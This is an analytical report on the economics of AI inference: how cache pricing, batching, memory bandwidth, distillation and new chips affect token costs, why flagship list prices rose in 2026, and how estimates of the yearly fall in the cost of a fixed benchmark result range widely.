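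The figures are consistent once the price cut is separated from the change in token use, so the table shows the cost of Fable 5.1's tokens at both the old and the new rate. The last row comes from *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), a developer's analysis of ten days of Claude Code logs.

| Measurement | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1, old cache price | Fable 5.1, new cache price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, per task, max effort | $3.14 | $5.16 | $3.76 |
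| Cognition, per task, medium effort | $5.84 | $4.99 | $2.68 |
| paddo, per turn | $0.42 | $0.45 | $0.26 |

The price cut alone saved Artificial Analysis 27%, Cognition 46% and paddo 43%, all close to Anthropic's range. It reduces spending on cache reads by three-quarters, so a 25% saving means cache reads were a third of the bill, and a 45% saving means they were 60%. Cognition's tasks were all agentic coding, while Artificial Analysis's index also includes questions that need little rereading.

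Fable 5.1 used more tokens than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index and fewer on Cognition's tasks. At the old cache price, it would have cost 64% more on the index and 15% less on the tasks. The effort setting probably explains much of this difference. According to a passage paddo quotes from Anthropic's guide to the model, Fable 5.1 may draft a long document in its reasoning at the top two settings and then write it out again as the answer. It is also more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite a whole file instead of editing part of it. In paddo's logs, full rewrites made up 44% of the new model's file operations and 16% of the old one's, though some of that work required new files.

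Fable 5.1 at one effort setting below max beat Fable 5 at max on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 13% less. Martin reports a larger saving on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, where Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Even at Fable 5's prices, Fable 5.1 would have cost about 40% less there.

Cognition's comparison uses the effort setting that suits Fable 5.1 best. FrontierCode penalizes changes that the task didn't call for, and at higher effort Fable 5.1 made more of them and scored below Fable 5. Cognition expects its own customers to save only 10% to 25% on real work. It doesn't explain why they would save less than its comparison suggests, but Devin already gives some work to cheaper models, so the price cut would apply to less of the bill.

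The same tests show that cache prices can change which model is cheaper per task. Fable 5.1 costs twice as much as Opus 5 for input and output, but on FrontierCode it cost 24% less per task, at $2.68 against $3.51. It used a third fewer tokens, and its cache reads cost half as much. At the old cache price, it would have cost 42% more than Opus 5.

The saving also depends on paying by the token. Anthropic's subscriptions instead give users a share of a weekly limit, and the company doesn't publish how much each kind of token counts toward it. According to paddo, subscribers complained on Reddit soon after the release that Fable 5.1 was using up their five-hour allowance in as little as 15 to 20 minutes. These are anecdotes, mostly from people using high effort settings or many subagents, but a model that writes more would use up an allowance faster if cached tokens still counted the same toward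 the limit.

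## Why a token costs less to produce, and why its price can still rise

Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by three-quarters in September 2026, but it doesn't publish what its tokens cost to produce. A token's list price depends on that cost and on the provider's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs.

> list price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Suppose a million output tokens cost $15 to produce and sell for $30, a margin of 50%. If better software lowers the production cost to $9, the provider can cut the price to $18 and keep the same margin, or leave the price at $30 and raise its margin to 70%. Serving a given model has become much cheaper, but list prices for flagship models have both risen and fallen.

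### Why memory limits text generation

Chips keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. They must move the weights to the arithmetic units before calculating anything. They also need the key-value cache, which holds the model's internal state for the text it has already processed.

During prefill, the chips process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so they can use each weight they fetch for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic speed limits the speed of this stage. During decoding, the model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the chips have to read both the weights and the key-value cache again for every new token.

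Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates processing times for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. If 100 users each have about 8,500 tokens of context, reading their caches adds about 0.05 milliseconds. The arithmetic also takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle about 95% of the time.

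The difference between prefill and decoding helps explain why output costs more than input. A busy rack takes about 12 times as long to process an output token as an input token, according to Epoch AI's formulas. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its large models, and OpenAI charged six times as much on GPT-5.5.

### Sharing each pass among many users

The rack reads the weights once per pass, however many users it is serving. Providers therefore batch requests so that one pass generates the next token for each of many users. The table shows the results of Epoch AI's formulas for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

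| Users served at once | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 766 |
| 1,740 | 667,000 | 383 |

Up to about 870 users, a larger batch lowers the cost per token because more users share each read of the weights. Beyond that, arithmetic speed is the limit, so adding users slows everyone down without reducing the cost per token further.

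The table assumes that the rack processes one batch's prompts while it generates text for another, so memory and arithmetic are both in use. Doing the two stages one after the other would take 67% longer with 870 users. The table also assumes that the chips run at their full rated speeds, but when Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, they reached only about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

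Batching also makes a large difference in measured results. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack that MLCommons, an industry group, published in November. The rack generated 804 tokens per second when handling five requests at once and 48,929, or 61 times as many, when handling 1,536. If the rack costs the same to run either way, the cost per token falls by 98%. But each user received 32 tokens per second instead of 161, and 90% of requests received their first token within 9.2 seconds instead of 0.2.

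Providers can therefore sell speed. OpenAI charges half the standard price for GPT-6 Astra when the work can wait and double for its fast mode. Anthropic also charges double for Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) attributes such speedups partly to smaller batches and reports that customers were paying six times the standard price for a similar speedup on Claude Opus 4.6.

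Long contexts make batching less effective because each request needs more computation and memory. With 25,000 input tokens per request, Epoch AI's rack reaches its limit at about 130 users instead of 870. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second from 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million from 128,000-token prompts. For most agents the gap would be smaller than this 40-fold difference, because they read most of their context from a cache, and the estimate treats each request as new.

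### Getting more from each read of memory

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first mistake and supplies the correct token there. If the first three of four guesses are right and the fourth is wrong, one pass produces four tokens. Epoch AI puts the gain at about threefold for decoding at a fixed batch size and 1.6 to 2 times overall, since drafting doesn't speed up prefill. The gain disappears once the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so a provider can't get the full savings from both batching and drafting.

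Shrinking the key-value cache also reduces memory traffic. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version, which takes three to four times as much arithmetic to use but is much quicker to read. Sparse attention reduces traffic further because each new token draws on only part of the context. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, combines sparse attention with heavier compression. According to DeepSeek, at a context of a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that the earlier V3.2 needed. The savings should be smaller on short prompts, where attention is a smaller part of the work.

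A more efficient design can still run slowly at first. Kan and colleagues report that on V4's release day, an Nvidia H200 chip generated about 150 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts. The older V3 reached 1,300 to 2,300 at the same speed per user. Kan and colleagues expected V4 to improve quickly as engineers tuned the software. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, cites a case in which software changes made the same hardware 19 times as fast.

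Agents' caches can also outgrow the fast memory. SemiAnalysis notes that operators then have to move cached text to ordinary memory or disks. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested this with V4-Pro on an eight-chip server handling 512 coding sessions at once. Adding shared storage raised output per chip-hour to 3.7 times its previous level. Without it, 60% of the prefill work went to reprocessing text. WEKA has an interest in this result, and the gain would be smaller for an operator whose caches already fit in memory.

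### Doing less arithmetic

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialized parts, called experts. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) counts this as an 18-fold saving in arithmetic. That figure compares V3 with a model of the same size that uses every parameter, so it isn't a measured saving at equal quality. The saving in memory traffic is smaller, because different users' tokens need different experts and a large batch ends up using nearly all of them.

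Providers also store and multiply numbers with fewer bits. Baseten, which hosts models for other companies, says halving the precision generally doubles a chip's arithmetic speed. It also halves the memory the weights take up. If Kimi K2.6's weights used 8 bits instead of 4, reading them would take 1.74 milliseconds per pass, and the output of a rack serving 870 users would fall by about 40%. Rounding the numbers can make a model less accurate, which limits how few bits a provider can use.

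Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a distilled version of GPT-5.3, built to run on Cerebras chips. Kan and colleagues stress that Spark is a different, less capable model, whereas fast mode runs the same model more quickly. A smaller model can save a lot where its answers are good enough. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro, so excluding attention, Flash needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic.

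### Better chips

Arithmetic speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), is a poor guide to how much text a chip can generate. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could handle.

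Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of the older H100 on the index for agentic work, according to Nexithon Technologies, but its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Connections between chips account for some of the gap. GB300 racks link 72 chips and have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of servers that link eight chips of the same generation.

These are modeled results, but a separate test also showed a large gain. Artificial Analysis measured how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while giving each agent 20 tokens per second. Forkast reports that GB300 racks served roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

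Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Total capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Much of the growth came from more chips. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before.

A more productive chip lowers the cost of a token only if its output rises more than its cost. Nexithon Technologies quotes Amazon's guidance that an H200 produces 3.8 times as much as a small L4 chip at 3.5 times the cost, which saves only 8% per token. Epoch AI found that, across the market, performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If that rate and the 1.8-fold gain applied in the same year, a dollar of chips would buy about 2.6 times as much agentic capacity. This is a rough upper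 estimate, because the two figures cover different periods and may count some of the same improvements.

### What happened to list prices

Flagship prices haven't fallen to match these savings. The table gives standard prices per million tokens and leaves out fast modes, long-context surcharges and "Pro" versions.

| Release | Model | Input | Output | Change from earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
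| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 | Down from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | Double GPT-5.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | Double Opus 4.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Down a fifth from Fable 5.1 |

The price of OpenAI's standard flagship rose from $2.50 for input and $15 for output in early April to $10 and $50 in September, although GPT-5.6 Sol was cheaper than GPT-5.5 in between. At Anthropic, whether prices rose or fell depends on which models one compares. Opus fell from $15 and $75 to $4 and $20 with Opus 5.5. But Anthropic added Fable above it, so its strongest widely available model now costs 60% more per token than its strongest one did a year ago.

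List prices also don't reflect the new tokenizer in Opus 4.7. Kan and colleagues report that Anthropic said the tokenizer could raise token counts by up to 35%.

Du looked for longer trends in 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted the models into three price tiers. A price's half-life is the time it takes to halve.

| Tier, by price per million input tokens | Half-life | Fall per year | Variation explained by the trend |
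|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship, over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

Prices in the cheaper tiers fell faster, but the method exaggerates the difference. A flagship whose price drops to $5 leaves the flagship tier, so the Opus cut in November 2025 would barely lower that tier's average. Du's example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, which the study elsewhere classes as a flagship, so the decline looks steeper. The flagship trend explains too little of the variation in prices for its half-life to be useful in forecasting.

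Du attributes almost all of the long-run decline to software and model design, and a slightly negative share to hardware. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the software share is a residual, the part of the decline that the measured inputs don't explain, and it can include the effects of price wars and thinner margins. Du dates the main change in the market to May 2024, when DeepSeek entered with a model at $0.14 and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5. Competition could have pushed prices down that month without a matching fall in production costs.

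### Why prices can rise

A new flagship is often a bigger model, which takes more memory and arithmetic per token. Kan and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first scale-up in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, since GPT-4.5. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) suspects that Fable 5 is larger than Opus, because it was slower and, without searching the web, showed more knowledge of his own software projects than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic hasn't disclosed either model's size. Willison also inferred the larger size partly from the high price, so his suspicion is weak evidence that size explains the price.

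Demand for tokens may also be growing faster than supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model would grow about 3.4 times a year, and estimated from rough indicators that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The gap would widen even at the 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity that Li later measured. Providers can close it by raising prices, rationing access or moving users to smaller models. The demand estimate is uncertain because it mixes tokens from large and small models, and some of the growth came from cheap models that take little capacity to run.

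Memory is part of the shortage. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, write that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production. Anthropic has rented all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic reduced usage quotas at busy times. A provider that can sell every token it produces has little reason to cut prices when its costs fall.

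The gap between list prices and costs may already be wide. GPT-5.5's output price was $30 per million tokens, 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's $4. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models and that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, sells close to cost. If both guesses are right, a million GPT-5.5 output tokens cost about $15 to produce, nearly four times as much as Kimi's, and the other $15 is OpenAI's margin. Du points to a similar price gap in early 2025, when DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its R1 reasoning model and OpenAI charged $15 for o1. R1's price shows that reasoning doesn't have to be expensive, but not what o1 cost to run.

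Subscriptions can also become more expensive to use without a change in their monthly price. On Fable 5's release day, Willison used $110.42 worth of tokens at list prices on a plan that costs $100 a month. Anthropic had said it would include the model in the plan only until June 22 and charge extra after that. Generous allowances haven't steadily disappeared, though, since Anthropic now offers Fable 5.2 to all its paying subscribers. The size of the subsidy is also unclear, because much of an agent's bill is for cache reads, and $110 worth of tokens at list prices may have cost Anthropic far less to provide.

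### What outsiders can't see

To estimate what a Claude or GPT token costs to produce, an outsider would need to know the model's size and design, the usual batch size, how much of the time the chips are busy and what the company pays for them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish none of these in enough detail. The hardware also varies, as Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

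Estimates from hardware specifications can be far off, even for an open-weight model. Before calibration, Epoch AI's model of Kimi overestimated speeds in the test runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for the busiest systems. Closed models have no public test runs that could be used to correct such an error.

Total spending doesn't show what a token costs to produce either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes training and research, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens it sells. The 20% price cut on Fable 5.2 could therefore reflect cheaper serving, a smaller model or a lower margin.

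## How fast the cost of a fixed result falls

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality range from less than a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 900 a year. Researchers all compare the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance at different dates, but they choose different levels, tests and periods, and some track the price of a token while others track the cost of the finished work. For software tasks, the best-supported range is a fall by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year, which halves the cost every three to five months.

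### Finding the cheapest model at each date

Most of the estimates use the same method. Researchers choose a benchmark score and note each date on which a model reached it at a new low price. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time, and its slope gives a constant annual rate of decline.

The table shows the record-low prices for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions. They come from Epoch AI's March 2025 study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. Prices are per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

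| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of 312 in 21 months, or a factor of about 27 a year. The fitted line gives 40 a year because it uses all six prices instead of just the first and last. The decline was uneven. The lowest price fell 115-fold between November 2023 and May 2024, then 8% over the next seven months.

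### The choice of score

The best-known early estimate is that the price per token for a fixed level of performance falls tenfold a year. It comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Llama model could match that score for $0.06 per million tokens. For a score of 83, the price fell 62-fold in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out, or about 12-fold a year.

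Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks and many more scores, and estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The estimate of 900 is for the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and is based on four models released over seven months. In that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of 62, and the fitted line extends that pace to a full year. No price in the study fell 900-fold, even over three years.

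Prices have generally fallen faster at higher scores and in more recent periods. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from a factor of 50 per year to a factor of 200.

The starting point may explain some of this, because Epoch AI used the scores of record-setting models, which are often expensive. If a developer releases such a model on Monday and a cheap one with the same score on Tuesday, the data show a large one-day price drop that would not appear if both had come out on Monday.

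The method also can't measure progress until some model reaches the score. METR (2026) notes that new models may reach scores that were almost impossible for older ones at any level of spending. A buyer who needed such a score would gain a lot from the new model, but there is no earlier price to compare with the new one.

### Price per token and cost per result

The fall in price per token overstates the fall in cost when newer models use more tokens for the same task. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1 million to complete a benchmark, while a new one costs $1 per million and uses 5 million. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost of the run has only halved, from $10 to $5.

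Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price study because they made this problem much worse. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark. The two measures differed most for models matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the run fell 200-fold.

Token prices can also understate the fall. In the FrontierMath comparison described earlier, token prices tripled, while the cost of the same score fell by about two-thirds in eight months. That is about a fivefold fall per year, at the low end of the 5 to 10 times a year that Epoch AI gave in February 2026 as the very rough overall trend.

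Erol and colleagues avoided the problem by tracking the lowest cost of getting a correct answer from either a model or a human expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, that cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME 2024. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of about 24 a year on MATH-500 and about 3 a year on AIME 2024. On basic arithmetic and knowledge questions, the cost dropped sharply at first and then leveled off.

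Two features of this method make the rates hard to compare with others. First, the fitted curve flattens toward a minimum cost, and the halving times apply only to the cost above that minimum, so the total cost falls more slowly. Second, when a model first solves a problem, the cost drops from an expert's fee to the model's price, so some of the decline reflects new abilities. Reasoning models cut the final cost on these two tests by 74% and 81%, even though their tokens were more expensive, so a study of token prices that leaves out these models misses that saving.

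Costs seem to have fallen even faster on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual programming tasks in machine learning. The cost per task of reaching a given score reportedly halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a roughly 64-fold drop each year.

### The cost of running a whole benchmark

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the total cost of running three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a practice version of AIME. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the cheapest provider's price for that model, taken from archived Artificial Analysis pages. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

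This corrects for wordier models because every extra token adds to the cost of the run. It also tracks the cost of a correct answer, since halving the cost of a run halves the cost per correct answer if the score stays the same.

Instead of following one score, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a single equation to models with many different scores.

> log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

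The logit of a score p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as more than a rise from 50% to 60%. β₁ measures how much cost increases with score at a given time, and β₂ is the annual change in the natural log of cost at a constant score. For GPQA Diamond, β₂ was about −1.67, which means the cost fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

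The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier model had already beaten on both score and cost. The remaining models are the ones a cost-conscious buyer would have considered.

| Benchmark | Fall per year, best-value models | 90% interval | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| Practice AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 1.6× |

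Gundlach and colleagues summarize the trend as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year. The result for SWE-bench Verified, the only software benchmark, comes from just 13 data points. Its interval runs from a moderate cost increase (a factor below 1) to a 32-fold fall. They also had no historical cache prices and used current ones instead, so their results don't reflect any past cuts in those prices.

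The rate again depends heavily on the score. Among models grouped by GPQA Diamond score, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

### Separating algorithms from chips and competition

A price can fall because models and software improve, because chips get cheaper or because providers accept thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the effect of margins by using open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to what they cost to run because hosts compete. They estimated that hardware costs fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, and divided the annual price decline by that factor to remove the effect of cheaper chips.

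| Fall per year, best-value models | GPQA Diamond | Practice AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, hardware removed | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The last row is the source of the widely quoted figure of about 3 times a year for algorithmic progress in inference. This estimate doesn't depend much on the hardware figure. The work cited for the hardware figure is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which suggests dividing by 1.3, for a result of about 3.5. The 49% improvement in the previous section would give 3.1.

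The contribution of competition is much less certain. Dividing the first row by the second leaves a factor of 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. The intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap so much that competition might explain anything from almost none of the fall to a large part of it.

The estimate depends most on which open-weight models it includes. When all of them are included, rather than only those offering the best value, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues think many developers were optimizing for something else, such as speed or other abilities. The factor of 3 therefore describes the best-value models, and the typical new open-weight model improved much less.

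In an earlier analysis of token prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the estimated rate of decline depended heavily on the method, even with the same kind of data. When they grouped open-weight models by score and followed the cheapest, prices fell about 12-fold a year, while a regression across the models gave a 3- to 4-fold fall. Input prices also fell almost twice as fast as output prices. The usual blended price gives input three-quarters of the weight, so it probably overstates the saving on work that is mostly reasoning.

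*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.2 figure in a model of AI progress but calls it a less than ideal estimate. The figure comes from two benchmarks and a small set of open-weight models over a short period, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

### What "algorithmic progress" means here

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, accepts the factor of 3 but disputes what people take it to mean. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) compares it with two other well-known figures. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. All three figures correspond to halving times of six to eight months, but they don't independently confirm each other, because Epoch AI's and Amodei's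 are about training a model and the factor of 3 is about running one.

Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in inference costs. As the largest models improve, the small ones trained on their output improve too and reach scores that used to require a bigger model. Gundlach and colleagues included distillation and better training data in their definition of algorithmic progress, so they disagree with Byrnes about the cause of the decline, not its size.

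How long the decline can last depends on its cause. If Byrnes is right, the cost of reaching a fixed score would fall more slowly once the largest models stopped improving. Engineers could still tune the software, but Byrnes argues that such tuning has a limit, because chips can't be in use more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit.

Byrnes doesn't measure the effect of distillation and disclaims expertise in the subject. Gundlach and colleagues' earlier analysis gives the argument some support. It found that the price per parameter had fallen less for high-quality models than for others, which suggests that much of the saving on high-quality models came from needing fewer parameters, though distillation is only one way to reduce the number needed.

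### Estimates from 2026

The most relevant new estimate is that the cost falls 13-fold a year. It comes from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026). According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the underlying study tracks the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and compares reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. This is close to the choice a buyer faces.

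Two other studies measured prices across the whole market with a hedonic index, which economists also use for computers. A regression estimates how prices vary with capability, and the index tracks the price of a fixed level of capability over time.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that the cost of a fixed result fell 71% a year, or by a factor of 3.4, between February 2024 and October 2026. They weighted each model by the number of its tokens sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Zhu didn't weight models by use and found that the cost fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's index fell in 2025 but not in the first seven months of 2026.

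These rates are lower partly because an average includes models that are poor value, while the threshold method follows only the cheapest. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the annual decline went from a factor of 7 to about 22 when Zhu gave popular models more weight.

Neither index includes savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and couldn't establish that it had fallen. Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so this result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figure of 13.

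| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021 to 2024 | Token price, one general-knowledge test | 10× |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2021 to 2025 | Token price, six benchmarks | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| Erol and colleagues | May 2024 to February 2025 | Cost per correct answer, mathematics | 3× and 24× |
| WeirdML | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Cost per programming task | About 64× |
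| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a benchmark run | 5× to 10× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | From 2023 | Cost of completing tasks | 13× |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Token price, weighted by use | 3.4× |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token price, unweighted | 1.7× |

Both market studies found that models rarely get much cheaper after release. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell 7% a year. Zhang and colleagues found a fall of 14%, but a rise of about 11% when they weighted models by use. Nearly all the savings therefore go to buyers who switch to newer models.

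### Why the fastest estimates may be too high

Some models have seen benchmark questions in training, which raises their scores without making them more useful. If this is more common among newer models, costs will seem to fall faster than they do. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found signs of contamination in six. Removing those six reduced the estimated annual fall in cost from 40% to 29% by Zhu's main method and from 53% to 30% by another, but hardly changed the ranking of the models. A leaderboard can therefore put models in roughly the right order while exaggerating how much better the new ones are, and a price index depends on the size of that improvement.

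Developers can also tune a small model to do well on exams. In Epoch AI's 2025 study, Microsoft's small Phi-4 set the final record-low price in 9 of the 21 trends. It matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond for $0.12, which produced the 900-fold rate. But it was not among the models that matched GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The cheapest of those models was Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and Epoch AI's fitted prices for Chatbot Arena imply a fall of about 180 times a year. Epoch AI now thinks the study is probably "unusually vulnerable" to contamination and tuning of this kind.

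Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a buyer who replaces a large model with a small distilled one may lose more quality than the scores show. It also expects models below some size to be inadequate for general work as agents, however well developers train them.

Many of Epoch AI's price trends are based on very few data points. The study required only four prices for a trend and had 36 distinct prices in total. The benchmark scores are also imprecise. Claude 3 Haiku matched GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond exactly, but the standard error is around 3 percentage points, and random guessing would score about 25% on these four-choice questions.

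When the data are noisy, even the type of regression affects the estimate. On WeirdML, three reasonable ways of fitting the line show the cost falling by a factor of about 33, 65 or 146 a year. On Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 short programming exercises, the same three methods give a factor of 31, a factor of 365 and a factor of more than 3,000.

Low prices may also be temporary. Zhang and colleagues found that the developers of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched them at low prices and later raised them. The usual method keeps counting a record-low price even after the offer ends. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded some price increases, which they traced to cheap hosts dropping old models. A launch discount saves buyers money while it lasts, but it is weak evidence of how fast costs will fall in future.

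### The range for software tasks

The cost of a fixed result has fallen fastest on short programming exercises. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the exercises on the Aider benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold fall in eight months. These exercises are much smaller than most real software jobs, and the starting price may have been high because few models could reach that score in 2024.

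SWE-bench Verified is closer to real work because its tasks are bugs from code repositories. Its estimate of 4.7 is a reasonable lower end for the range, though the evidence for it is weak. The upper end, 13, comes from a newer study that measures the cost of tasks directly but includes tasks other than software. A rate of 30 or more is possible for some kinds of programming, but it shouldn't be the default assumption for a large project.

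There is no long-run estimate for whole programs. In Vals AI's translation tests, how much the cost has changed recently depends on the score a buyer needs. By early December, GPT-6.1 Sol had beaten the score of Claude Opus 5, released in July, at about a ninth of the cost. At a score of about 45%, the cost hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude Haiku 5.5. Only one model completed any of the translations, so there is no trend yet in the cost of a complete translation.

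## Why the hardest tasks cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring AI model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while reaching a fixed score on the same benchmarks became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress will keep pushing costs up. Critics reply that newer models cost more largely because they do bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. The evidence mostly supports the critics, except near the limit of what a model can do, where costs rise steeply.

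### Progress that comes from spending more

Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how inference can get cheaper while record scores get more expensive. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. Their estimate of the growth rate is uncertain because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond, and only five each on SWE-bench Verified and the practice AIME.

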